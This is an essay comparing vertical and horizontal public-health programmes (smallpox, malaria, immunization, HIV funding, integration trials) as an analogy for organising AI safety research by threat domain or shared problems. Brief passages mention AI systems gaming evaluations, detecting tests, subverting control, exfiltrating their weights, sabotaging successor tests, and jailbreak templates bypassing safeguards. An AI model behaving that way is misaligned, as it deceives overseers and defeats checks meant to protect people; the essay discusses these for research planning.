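# Should AI safety be organized by threat domain or around shared core problems?

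## Vertical and horizontal work, in health and in AI

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse AI systems or because the systems act against their developers' wishes. Anyone who funds this work has to decide how to divide it, and that decision affects what is left undone. Suppose a laboratory or charitable funder has money for thirty researchers. It could hire fifteen to find out whether AI models help people make biological weapons, and fifteen to find out whether the models help people break into computer networks. Or it could hire ten to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, ten to make models withstand attacks, and ten to improve the tests, with the work of all thirty applying to both the biological and cyber problems.

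Public health has argued over a similar choice for about sixty years. C. L. Gonzalez set out the two options in a 1965 paper for the World Health Organization (WHO), which the health economist Anne Mills quotes in *Mass campaigns versus general health services*. A vertical approach tackles one health problem "by means of single-purpose machinery". A horizontal approach tackles health problems "on a wide front and on a long-term basis", through the permanent institutions that make up the general health services. The usual example of a vertical approach is smallpox eradication, a single campaign against one virus that ends when the virus is gone. A general clinic is horizontal. Its nurse may see a feverish child, a pregnant woman and a man with a broken wrist in one morning, and next year will deal with whatever has become common by then.

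Gonzalez wanted countries to coordinate and combine disease campaigns with permanent health services, with unified general services as the eventual goal. Countries need permanent services in the long run, but a campaign against one disease can improve health much sooner. Malaria programmes show how planners meant the combination to work. Dedicated workers went from house to house on a regular cycle, asking about fevers, taking blood samples and treating cases. Once cases had become rare, village health workers and local health centres, which had many other duties, would take over the search. In Nepal, Mills notes, the handover began with six districts in 1974 and did not happen on a large scale until 1988. Gonzalez thought the decision to run a campaign should depend on how much the disease mattered, what the population wanted, whether the technical tools existed and whether anyone could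 carry it out. People still argue in these terms, including Gold (2025), who complains in *Vertical dominance* of a bias against horizontal health interventions.

### The vocabulary of AI safety

A threat domain is a class of harm, such as cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, or manipulation. A shared core problem is a technical problem that affects many of those domains. One is alignment, which means getting an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions. Another is robustness, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system do harm. Oversight (people's ability to watch and correct what a system does) and reliable evaluation are also shared problems. Domain work corresponds to a vertical programme in health, and shared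 work corresponds to general health services. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* makes nearly the same distinction, between "domain specific" and "generalised" research.

The division between misuse and misalignment is different from this one, although the two are easy to confuse. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. It can arise without anyone meaning harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

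Misuse and misalignment can both cause harm in the same domain. A cyberattack is misuse if a criminal orders it, and misalignment if an AI agent launches it against its developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It sorts risks by whether the user or the system has bad intent, because the remedies differ, and deliberately does not sort them by domain. It also acknowledges that a case can involve both. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

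Work against misalignment can even make misuse worse, because an AI system that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a poisoner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment need not do so in principle. A model would refuse the poisoner if it were aligned to a careful developer rather than to its user, so alignment protects against misuse only when the developer's intentions come first.

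A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, which estimate how likely an exchange is to lead to harm. They can also restrict a risky model to vetted users.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. In the procedure Shah and colleagues describe, a developer works out how an attacker could cause severe harm, builds tasks that stand in for the abilities the attacker would need, and sets the score at which the danger starts. Only a model that scores above that level needs safeguards against the danger, and a team of friendly attackers then tries to break through them. An uplift study measures how much the model helps people by comparing participants who attempt a task with the model to others who have, for example, only the internet.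 Both kinds of test need domain knowledge and shared method, because a virologist has to choose the biology tasks and people who study testing have to judge whether the resulting score can be trusted.

### Four ways to be separate

A health programme can be separate in some respects and shared in others. *When do vertical (stand-alone) programmes have a place in health systems?* (Atun, Bennett and Duran, 2008), a policy brief for a WHO conference of European ministers, names four elements that should be distinguished: governance, organization, funding and service delivery. Tuberculosis clinics in many former Soviet countries were separate in nearly every respect, with their own budgets, management and channels for treating patients. In many countries, immunization had its own unit in the health ministry and its own money, much of it from foreign donors, but children were vaccinated at the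 same clinics that treated everything else. Elsewhere, immunization shared its budget, building and management with other services, but a dedicated team gave the vaccinations once a week. According to a review cited in the brief, even the smallpox campaign was able to use existing health workers instead of building a parallel structure.

Integration, which means moving a separately run service wholly or partly into general services, can therefore be a modest step. A clinic that offers a mother family planning advice when she brings her child in for a vaccine has joined two services without merging their funding. Atun and colleagues describe a continuum, with polio eradication near the vertical end and primary care at the horizontal end, and they ask anyone who argues about verticality to state which element they mean.

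The same four elements carry over to AI fairly well.

| Element | The question in AI | A separate arrangement | A shared arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who sets the thresholds? | Biologists decide how much biological capability is too much; cyber experts do the same for hacking | One board sets every threshold by a common method |
| Organization | How does an institution draw its teams? | A biology team and a cyber team, each with its own engineers | A robustness team and an evaluation team that serve every domain |
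| Funding | How do funders earmark grants? | Money for biological risk only | Money for alignment or testing methods, whatever the domain |
| Delivery | Which safeguards does a developer deploy? | A filter for biology alone | One system of refusal training and monitoring for all harms |

The answer can differ from row to row. A funder might earmark a grant for biological risk and a panel of biologists might set the threshold, while the protection reaches users through the same monitoring system that screens for everything else, much as a donor's vaccine reaches a child through an ordinary clinic. People could reasonably call that arrangement either siloed or integrated. Much of the disagreement about how to organize AI safety may arise because one side is thinking of budgets and the other of software.

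### Cases that are hard to sort

A rough way to tell vertical work from horizontal work is to ask whether it would still be useful if a single danger vanished. If every pathogen became harmless, a list of laboratory steps that a model must not explain would be worthless, but a method for catching models that deliberately underperform on tests would keep nearly all its value. Most work is easy to sort this way, but some of the most important work is not.

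Loss of control is hard to classify as vertical or horizontal. The term roughly means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Regulators treat it as a domain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers always to assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The UK AI Security Institute likewise counts "Autonomous Systems" among its domains. But its team of that name studies whether models can subvert the measures meant to control them and whether they are inclined to, which are questions of oversight and alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places loss of control within general research on control. It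 also notes that models already exploit loopholes in evaluations and can often detect that they are being tested, so the results deserve less trust. This problem affects a biology team's results as much as any other team's.

The ingredients of loss of control also overlap with other domains. Bengio and colleagues explain that a system needs the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The capabilities they name include persuasion, which a manipulation team would study anyway, and offensive abilities that could stop people from regaining control, which belong to the cyber domain. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) observe that persuasion and autonomous replication (a system copying itself onto new machines) also matter for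 misuse, which makes money spent on testing for them "multipurpose".

Still, loss of control differs from misalignment, which is a reason to keep it on the list of domains. Uuk and colleagues point out that strong enough safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control in many ways besides misalignment, and that enough disruption could cause this without any AI system gaining control for itself. It is probably tidiest to classify the harm and the work separately. Loss of control is a class of harm and can be listed beside cyberattack, but most of the work against it is shared with other domains.

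The label "biology filter" misleads in a different way, because it names a domain while the machinery is general. A classifier that blocks questions about making a virus more dangerous can work the same way as one that blocks requests for malicious software, but learn from different examples. Choosing the examples takes domain knowledge, since somebody has to decide which questions a vaccine researcher needs answered and which mostly help an attacker. Cyber researchers at the AI Security Institute build collections of such examples, sorting prompts by whether an answer would be harmful on balance. Weaknesses can be general too. When the institute tested AI agents on malicious tasks, it found that simple universal jailbreak templates, stock wordings that get a model past its safeguards, needed only some adapting to work on agents. The institute has one safeguards team, which works with the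 cyber team and the team that covers dangerous science. So a biology filter can have separate governance, with biologists deciding what it blocks, but largely shared delivery.

Automated AI research fits neither category well. This capability, AI systems building better AI systems, affects every threat domain at once. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that it will start a feedback loop, in which automated research produces more and better AI, which then does more research. That would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. The biology and cyber teams would both have to test a stronger model before they had finished testing the last one.

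*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) adds a route through misalignment. If a developer hands AI research over to misaligned agents, those agents could sabotage the tests of the next system. The developer might then unknowingly put a more capable misaligned successor to work on research with too few safeguards, and the cycle would repeat.

Work on overseeing AI systems that do research is better counted as shared, because the reason to monitor automated research would remain if any one threat domain were removed. This holds even where a developer's policy lists automated research as another threat. It seems to fit on such a list because evaluators can measure research ability the way they measure hacking ability, with a set of tasks and a threshold.

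Where the thirty researchers should go remains an open question, and four considerations bear on it: neglected gaps, common causes, measurable results and duplicated effort. Atun and colleagues record a version of each in the health debate. International agencies turned to separate programmes partly because general services in poor countries had often failed to deliver high-priority treatments, and some AI threats may likewise be neglected until someone is assigned to them. Common causes matter because a separate programme suits a disease with a single specific cause but works badly when conditions occur together. In parts of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, for example, a drug user with both HIV and tuberculosis might have to attend three different institutions. Measurable results favour separate programmes, which make it clear who must deliver what and on what budget. Duplicated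 effort counts against them, because parallel structures compete for the same scarce staff, who then have to report to several managers.

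## What disease campaigns achieved and what they left behind

The WHO led campaigns against smallpox and malaria in the decades after the Second World War, and only the smallpox campaign reached its goal. Much of the case for vertical programmes rests on the smallpox campaign, and much of the case against them rests on the malaria campaign. People still disagree about how much the way the campaigns were organized explains why only one succeeded.

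### Smallpox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Vaccination in Islamic countries*. In 1959, the WHO's member states resolved to eradicate it. They made slow progress and launched an intensified programme in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

The smallpox campaign's main tool was a vaccine that gave long-lasting protection from a single dose, but most of the early supply was poor. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review of 118 publications on the campaign, reports that when the WHO first tested vaccine from more than 40 countries, fewer than 10% of the samples were acceptable. WHO advisers then wrote simple production manuals and helped the laboratories improve. The share of batches that met the standard rose to 31% in 1967 and 96% in 1976. Technicians also developed a two-pronged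 needle that held a drop of vaccine between its points. *Smallpox Eradication* explains that almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population everywhere. That worked in some countries and failed in others, because the people vaccinators missed were not spread evenly. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated. The area still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the remaining 5%. Elsewhere, vaccinators raised their totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren, who were easy to find.

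The programme then switched to what its staff called surveillance-containment. Health workers looked for cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated the people around them. Small teams visited every health unit in their area to make sure it reported each week, and asked at schools and markets about cases. When a unit reported smallpox, a team came quickly. Donald Henderson, who directed the WHO campaign, thought these visits improved reporting more than any number of government directives. In Bangladesh, the programme stopped transmission after it gave up on vaccinating 80% of the country and focused on the northern districts that were reporting cases.

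Smallpox suited this method unusually well. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists several reasons. The virus infected only humans, so animals could not reintroduce it, and it never lay dormant in a patient. People recognized the disease easily. Successful vaccination left a visible skin reaction, so even untrained staff could check the work. Cohen adds that infection without symptoms was very rare and that the disease spread fairly slowly, with each patient infecting roughly 3.5 to 6 others. A team that heard about an outbreak therefore had a good chance of containing it.

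Henderson wanted a distinct programme with its own funds, targets and full-time technical staff. He thought little of the alternative, writing that the horizontal programmes he had seen "best describe the sleeping postures of the workers". Yet his campaign relied on ordinary health services to identify and report cases, and added its own searches. Cohen calls this a hybrid. Of the four elements that Atun and colleagues distinguish, the campaign had separate governance and some separate funding, but shared much of its delivery with ordinary health services.

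The hybrid was also cheap. Henderson said that most endemic countries spent little more on eradicating smallpox than they had already been spending on control. International contributions through the WHO, including donated vaccine, came to about $100 million between 1967 and 1979. He credited the improvement to field supervision and clear objectives, which put idle health workers to use.

These figures leave out some of the campaign's drawbacks. Vaccinators in Bangladesh worked amid a cholera epidemic they could do nothing about, which frustrated the villagers. Some teams there broke down doors and vaccinated people by force. Cohen also warns that most published accounts come from the campaign's American and European directors, so there is reason to be a little wary of how much they credit good management. Henderson himself allowed that luck may have played a part: "Had the effort begun a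 year earlier or later, it might have failed."

### Malaria

The WHO's member states approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955. It relied on DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months after workers spray it on a wall. Workers had to apply older sprays every week but DDT only once or twice a year, so a well-organized programme could cover large rural areas.

*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes a campaign much more rigid than the one against smallpox. A WHO expert committee prescribed organizations independent of the ordinary health bureaucracy, which were to carry out a standard plan almost perfectly. Countries received international money only if they adopted the committee's goal and methods. Programmes dropped older measures such as draining marshes. The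 planners believed they already knew everything they needed to, so they saw little use for research. They preferred newly trained staff to experienced malariologists who might want to change the plan.

Spraying was supposed to interrupt transmission within a few years, and general health services would eventually take over the house-to-house search for cases. But nobody had a clear idea of how to organize a search that would find the last cases. When managers demanded precise rules for when to stop spraying, the committee gave them some indicators, including fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people, which it later tightened to 0.1. It also told them to consider what local services could handle, but managers used the numbers as thresholds.

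The malaria campaign achieved more than its reputation suggests. *The Global Health System* credits it with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them relatively rich or islands, along with a few poor countries with good health services and seasonal malaria. The campaign excluded much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. Elsewhere, malaria returned to places that had seemed free of it. Sri Lanka, which malariologists had treated as a model, had a major epidemic in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 the WHO's member states accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should aim to control it instead.

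One explanation for the failure, which Atun and colleagues report, is that the programme never integrated its search for cases with general health services. A good deal of evidence supports this. Malaria staff earned more than other health workers and reported to heads of state instead of health ministries, according to Cohen, and they measured the disease mainly through their own surveys. Sri Lanka's surveillance system did not react to four years of worsening figures before the epidemic. Nájera and colleagues observe that many countries that eliminated malaria had long-running control programmes, which had helped to build rural health services. The WHO recognized the gap by 1962 and began a programme, mainly for Africa, to develop the necessary infrastructure, but it had no model of the minimum infrastructure needed.

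Insecticide resistance is a rival explanation. Greek mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT by 1951, before the global campaign started. Researchers confirmed in 1960 that some malaria parasites could survive chloroquine, a standard drug. By the mid-1960s there was also evidence that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding contact with the insecticide.

Malaria's biology hindered the campaign in other ways too. *Global Fight against Malaria* explains that DDT worked best where malaria came in seasonal peaks and less well where transmission was high all year. A trial at Garki in northern Nigeria achieved a high level of control by combining spraying with preventive drugs, but *Resurgent and delayed malaria* notes that the disease quickly returned to its old level once the work stopped. Malaria cases were also harder to find than smallpox cases, which even a schoolchild could point out,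 because many people carry malaria without symptoms and even a well-run clinic will miss those who stay at home.

Malaria control also depended on continued funding. The United States supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria account and stopped paying in 1963. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) collected 75 cases from the 1930s onwards in which malaria rose again after control efforts had suppressed it. Published accounts attributed 68 of them at least in part to a weakened control programme, and only 24 to drug or insecticide resistance. The most common reason for the weakening was a shortage of funds or other resources. In India, for example, annual cases had fallen to about 100,000 by 1965. After American supplies of DDT ended, the country could not make or buy enough to replace them, and by 1976 there were 6 million cases.

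These counts should be read with some care, because one resurgence could have several causes and only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with any in-depth analysis. The review also explains why countries lost their gains, not why eradication was never within reach in tropical Africa. Poor integration seems to explain well why Sri Lanka noticed its epidemic so late. It explains the overall failure less well, since a clinic network could not have made DDT work against resistant mosquitoes or bought the insecticide that India lacked.

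Malaria control did not recover after governments folded it into primary care in the late 1970s. It lost visibility, and from 1975 to 1994 donors gave less than $20 million a year for it. According to Mills, Gonzalez had noted in 1965 that general services in several places failed to keep a disease down after the first phase of a campaign. Nájera and colleagues want both permanent services rooted in the community for lasting elimination and disciplined campaigns for outbreaks.

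### Alma-Ata and the short list

The malaria programme's setbacks helped to turn health planners towards primary care. In September 1978, some 3,000 delegates from 134 governments and 67 international organizations met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan. They approved a declaration on primary health care by acclamation, with the goal of "Health for All by the Year 2000". The declaration defined primary care to include health education, food, clean water, sanitation, maternal and child care, immunization, control of local diseases, treatment of common illnesses and essential drugs. In a history of the conference, Cueto (2004) stresses its opposition to top-down campaigns and overspecialized medicine. The delegates wanted a larger role for lay health workers and communities, and they treated health as part of social and economic development.

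Walsh and Warren replied within about a year in *Selective Primary Health Care* (1980; first published in 1979). They called the Alma-Ata goal "above reproach" but too expensive to reach soon. As an interim strategy, they proposed ranking diseases by how common, deadly and disabling they were, and by how easily health workers could control them. Malaria ranked far above Lassa fever and roundworm because it killed about a million children in Africa alone and cheap measures worked against it. Lassa fever killed 30% to 66% of patients in its few known outbreaks, but there was no practical way to prevent it. Roundworm infected a billion people but seldom killed anyone.

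Walsh and Warren proposed a short list of measures. Children would get vaccines against measles, diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and in malarial areas the youngest would get chloroquine for fevers. Pregnant women would get a tetanus vaccine. Health workers would encourage breastfeeding and hand out packets of oral rehydration salts to replace fluid lost through diarrhoea. A mobile unit could deliver all this by visiting every four to six months. They estimated that the package would cost $200 to $250 for each infant or child death it prevented, compared with a median of $700 for basic primary care and at least $3,600 for community water and sanitation.

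The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because nobody had yet tried such a package. Its cost was projected for an imaginary district of 500,000 people in Africa, whereas the figures for primary care came from real projects. Those projects cost from $144 to $20,000 per infant death prevented, so the cheapest cost less than the projection. Walsh and Warren also counted only deaths, and acknowledged that this left out other benefits, such as the time women save when they no longer have to carry water. Briscoe, in *Water Supply and Health in Developing Countries*, objected that the method was biased against programmes with multiple outputs. The objection applies to horizontal programmes generally, because they are meant to produce many benefits at once.

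Donors liked the selective version of primary care. From the early 1980s, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, promoted four measures: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunization. These had clear targets that were quick to report on, though whether that is an advantage is open to question. Kenneth Newell, who had helped develop the idea of primary care at the WHO, called the selective approach "a counter-revolution". *The 2018 Astana Declaration on Primary Health Care, is it useful?* credits selective programmes with quickly reaching high coverage but criticizes them for taking decisions away from communities.

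Comprehensive care was hardly tried. The WHO had little money for training auxiliary staff or building health centres, and many doctors resisted the idea. Cueto describes Latin American health ministries that set up an underfunded primary care programme and then concentrated on one or two of UNICEF's four measures. The disappointing record of primary care after 1978 is therefore poor evidence of what a properly funded version would have achieved.

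### Immunization

Both the Alma-Ata declaration and Walsh and Warren's list included immunization, and it did not clearly belong to either camp. The WHO's member states had created the Expanded Programme on Immunization in 1974, a decision that *The World of Immunization* attributes to the progress against smallpox. The programme covered tuberculosis, measles, diphtheria, whooping cough, tetanus and polio. At the time, fewer than 5% of the world's infants were getting vaccines against these diseases. By 1980 about 20% were getting three doses of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but in the poorest countries only 5% were.

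UNICEF led an immunization drive that began in 1984. Colombia ran a national campaign with help from teachers, priests, police officers, journalists and Red Cross volunteers. The share of Colombian infants who received the combined vaccine rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990.

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, a modelling study of the programme's first fifty years, estimates that vaccination against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths, 146 million of them among children under five. It attributes 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality to vaccines. The study compares history with a scenario without vaccination, so it can't be used to judge which way of delivering vaccines works best.

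Immunization programs kept a campaign's numerical targets and had their own refrigerated supply chain, but they relied on ordinary clinics to give the vaccines. This probably worked as well as it did because a nurse can give a standard dose on a known schedule without having to diagnose anything.

Polio eradication is the more vertical branch of this work, and it has had both good and bad side effects. The research that Atun and colleagues collected includes complaints about health workers who kept returning to the same communities for a single purpose, but also describes campaigns that handed out vitamin A on national immunization days. The best-known benefit came in Nigeria in 2014, when Ebola reached Lagos. In *The Way We Were*, Dunavan and Rosenthal (2017) interviewed Gerald Keusch, a former head of the international health centre at the US National Institutes of Health. He credits the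 polio programme's contact tracers, whom Nigeria quickly reassigned to Ebola, with helping to halt the outbreak. They could switch because contact tracing is a general skill, even though a single-disease programme had trained them. Julia Walsh, interviewed for the same article nearly forty years after her paper with Warren, said that the tension between vertical and horizontal "has been overstated".

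### Patients with several diseases

The health services of the former Soviet Union and its neighbours show vertical organization at its worst. A drug user might have to attend separate institutes for addiction, HIV and tuberculosis, plus a dispensary for sexually transmitted infections if he or she also sold sex. Atun and colleagues wrote in 2008 that this was hard to change because local officials who wanted to join up the services could not move money between them, and powerful groups inside the system resisted reform.

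The same policy brief connects this arrangement to the region's epidemics. The 13 countries with the highest rates of multidrug-resistant tuberculosis were all in the WHO's European Region, and the eastern part of the region had some of the fastest-growing HIV epidemics. The connection is plausible because tuberculosis treatment takes months and patients who stop early can develop resistant infections. But the Soviet collapse disrupted public health in many ways at once. Cohen and colleagues describe how war and the loss of Soviet support damaged malaria control in Azerbaijan and Tajikistan in the same years. Separate institutes plausibly made care harder to get for the patients most likely to spread more than one disease, but it would be too strong to say that they caused the epidemics.

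### HIV money and the aid cuts

Donors returned to vertical programmes on a large scale in the 2000s. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002, and the United States launched PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, in 2003. PEPFAR pays for HIV testing, prevention and treatment, and the US government credits it with saving more than 25 million lives. Whatever the exact number, PEPFAR brought treatment to millions of people whom general health services were not reaching.

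Much of this money bypassed governments. *Is the New Pandemic Fund Where Vertical Can Finally Meet Horizontal?*, from the think tank Center for Global Development, calculated that governments received 80% of the Global Fund's disbursements in 2003 and 40% in 2021. It found little evidence that the spending improved health systems as a whole. Non-governmental organizations could often work faster than a weak ministry, but they ran well-funded projects near public clinics that lacked medicines, and sometimes electricity and water.

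In the 2023 Lusaka Agenda, governments and the global health initiatives themselves agreed to move towards priorities set by countries, more domestic financing and integrated services. The African Union endorsed the agenda. Progress was bound to be slow. CGD's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* notes that the Global Fund does not expect to leave South Africa until well into the 2030s, even though its budget is shrinking.

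In 2025 the United States froze most foreign aid and closed USAID, the agency that had delivered much of it. The University of Washington's *Despite calls for integration, vertical programs and NGOs continue to dominate US health assistance* describes devastating job losses among health workers at the organizations that had carried out American programmes. People who depended on those organizations risked losing care altogether. The article puts the overall reduction in external aid at 21%.

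CGD takes the USAID shutdown as proof that services risk collapse when heavily earmarked funding ends. An older example comes from the highlands of western Kenya, where WHO-supported spraying cut the share of people infected with malaria to 2% or less. In 1957 the cost passed to the local government, which found that spraying would take the district's entire health budget. Spraying stopped, and malaria had increased strikingly by 1959.

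But earmarking is only part of what went wrong in these cases. A general clinic that relied on the same foreign donor would have lost its money too. CGD argues that a health system no longer needs the donor once it matures. That may take a very long time, because the governments of low-income countries spend about $17 per person on health each year, and CGD cites an estimate of $79 for a package of essential services. (The CGD post discloses that its writer has long managed an initiative of the kind it recommends funding.) Organizing the programs separately probably made the damage harder to repair, since a ministry cannot easily take over staff it never employed and patient records it never kept.

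In September 2025 the US government published its America First Global Health Strategy, which made many of the standard criticisms of vertical programmes. It said they suffered from "lack of coordination", duplicated work, missed chances to use one investment against several diseases, and were hard to fit into national health systems. It also called the network of American-funded partner organizations "duplicative and highly inefficient". Under the new policy, the US would make agreements directly with governments, whose health ministries would eventually lead much of the training and management.

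Funding has changed much less than the language used to describe it. In countries such as Kenya, Uganda and Mozambique, well over two thirds of the funding under the new strategy still goes to HIV, according to the University of Washington article, which draws on analyses by KFF, a health policy research organization, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Many of the agreements keep much of the old structure of partner organizations, although most of the partners will now be local. This may be partly due to the strategy's promise to maintain supplies and front-line health workers. People with HIV need their drugs for life, so a government that takes over an HIV programme has to keep paying for it and cannot safely redirect the money.

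## What studies comparing separate and integrated services found

We can't compare the smallpox campaign with the same campaign organized differently, so its history can't show how much the organization mattered. A few researchers have compared places that organized the same services differently. Some ran randomized trials, which assign clinics or patients to an arrangement by chance. Others ran controlled before-and-after studies, which follow two groups of clinics while only one changes. Most of these studies measured whether people used a service, and only some measured whether anyone became healthier.

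### Adding a service and merging one

Dudley and Garner collected studies of this kind from low- and middle-income countries in a 2011 review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. They found nine: five randomized trials and four controlled before-and-after studies. According to Cochrane's *Integrating healthcare services in low- and middle-income countries*, five of the nine tested adding or linking a new service to an existing one, as when a tuberculosis clinic starts to offer HIV tests. The other four compared a separate service with the same service inside routine care.

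The main results below come from *Does integration of primary healthcare services improve healthcare delivery and outcomes?* (SUPPORT Summaries, 2017), which summarizes the review for policymakers and grades the certainty of each result.

| Place and size | What changed | Without the change | With the change | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, 16 clinics | Immunization clinics promoted family planning | Monthly family planning users rose by 23 | Rose by 107 | Low |
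| Zambia, 251 couples | An HIV counselling service added family planning | 33% started a contraceptive other than condoms or similar barriers | 79% | Moderate |
| South Africa, 9,080 patients | Clinics for sexually transmitted infections offered HIV tests | 48% had a test | 58% | Moderate |
| South Africa, 754 patients | Tuberculosis clinics offered HIV tests | 7% had a test | 20% | High |
| Tanzania, 7 truck stops | General clinics replaced a separate service for sexually transmitted infections | Baseline | Attendance after referral was 46% lower | Low |
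| Zimbabwe, 11,980 adults | A joint community and clinic programme replaced the government's vertical service | 56% of men with sexually transmitted infections got effective treatment | 76% | High |

Adding a service usually increased use, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that it improved health, and Dudley and Garner conclude that it probably does not. But the Zambian trial was too small to tell. In that trial, 22% of couples with the usual service had a pregnancy within a year, compared with 20% of those who were also offered family planning. That result is compatible with anything from a 47% reduction in the pregnancy rate to a 48% increase.

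Full merger did worse. In the four studies that tested it, use of the specific service tended to fall, people knew less about it and were less satisfied, and child survival did not improve. The Tanzanian trial shows why these results need careful interpretation. It offered treatment to women who lived around truck stops, many of them partners of the drivers. The separate service was open after hours, but the general clinics were not. Attendance may have fallen because the women lost the evening hours, and a general clinic that stayed open late might have done just as well. Dudley and Garner write in their results that full integration "may" decrease use and in their conclusions that it "probably" does, but "may" seems closer to the evidence.

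The Zimbabwean trial is more favourable to integration, but it has a similar problem. The joint programme added peer education, condoms and better clinic care, so the trial tested extra resources as well as a different way of organizing services. Treatment improved for men but not for women, and there was no clear difference in new HIV infections.

None of the nine studies reported costs, even though saving money is one of the main reasons to merge services.

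### Why the WHO brief was more favourable

Atun and colleagues concluded in a 2008 policy brief that the limited evidence favoured integrated services for HIV, mental health and certain infections. They knew that an earlier version of the Cochrane review had found only five usable studies and no clear benefit. They chose to include weaker designs as well, such as case studies and uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons, partly because so few rigorous studies existed and partly because trials provide little information about the politics of reform.

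They also covered different places. Dudley and Garner excluded rich countries, while most of the brief's evidence on mental health came from those countries. Studies there found that patients whose family doctors treated their depression had better results, and that patients with panic disorder had more days free of anxiety at about the same total cost. The brief's evidence on infections relied heavily on case studies of the separate institutes in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Those case studies cannot show how the same patients would have fared in an underfunded general clinic.

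In the brief's most striking HIV result, new infections in Tanzania fell by 40% after primary care clinics began treating other sexually transmitted infections. This is good evidence that treating those infections can help, but not much evidence about how to organize services, because a separate clinic that gave the same treatment might have achieved the same reduction.

In *Integration of priority population, health and nutrition interventions into health systems*, Atun, de Jongh and colleagues (2011) applied Cochrane's stricter methods to a wider field. They screened 8,274 records and kept 12 studies. Four concerned the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, which Dudley and Garner had left out. This approach trains health workers to check a sick child for several common conditions instead of treating only the one the mother mentions.

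In rural Tanzania, researchers compared two districts that used this approach with two that did not. Health workers in the first two districts checked 95% of children for cough, diarrhoea and fever, compared with 36% in the other two. They prescribed the right antibiotics or malaria drugs to 73%, compared with 35%. The approach cost about $11 a year per child, while routine care cost $16. Child mortality ended up 13% lower, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance. A randomized trial in Bangladesh compared 20 facilities with 20 others and found a similar improvement in treatment. Some of the improvement surely came from training, which would probably have helped in a single-disease clinic too.

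The other eight studies dealt with mental health and addiction in the United States and Britain. In one trial, an addiction programme in Sacramento gave some patients primary medical care inside the treatment unit and sent the rest to separate clinics. Integrated care helped patients who also had medical or psychiatric conditions related to their addiction. Of these patients, 69% of those with integrated care were abstinent, against 55% of those sent elsewhere. Among patients without such conditions, 66% were abstinent with integrated care and 73% with separate care, which is not a significant difference.

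In a project with older American veterans, patients kept 71% of their appointments when primary care clinics offered mental health treatment, compared with 49% when they had to go to a specialist service. But those with major depression improved more with the specialists, by 10.2 points on a standard scale compared with 7.5. Atun and colleagues found the studies too few and too inconsistent to support any general conclusion about integration.

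### What earlier reviews found

Mills reviewed vertical and horizontal programmes in Africa in 1983, from an economist's point of view. She found little data on costs, but concluded that certain features made vertical programmes efficient, which the brief by Atun and colleagues lists as set objectives, clear plans, well-defined procedures, targeted activities and dedicated monitoring. Integrated services often lacked staff, drugs and proper supervision. Henderson gave much the same explanation for the success of the smallpox campaign.

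Nothing on Mills's list strictly requires a separate programme, since a general clinic can also have clear objectives and a supervisor who visits. But these seem to have been easier to get from a donor who cared about one disease than from a health ministry that had to spread its money over all health services, so the argument for separate programmes is as much about funding and management as about structure.

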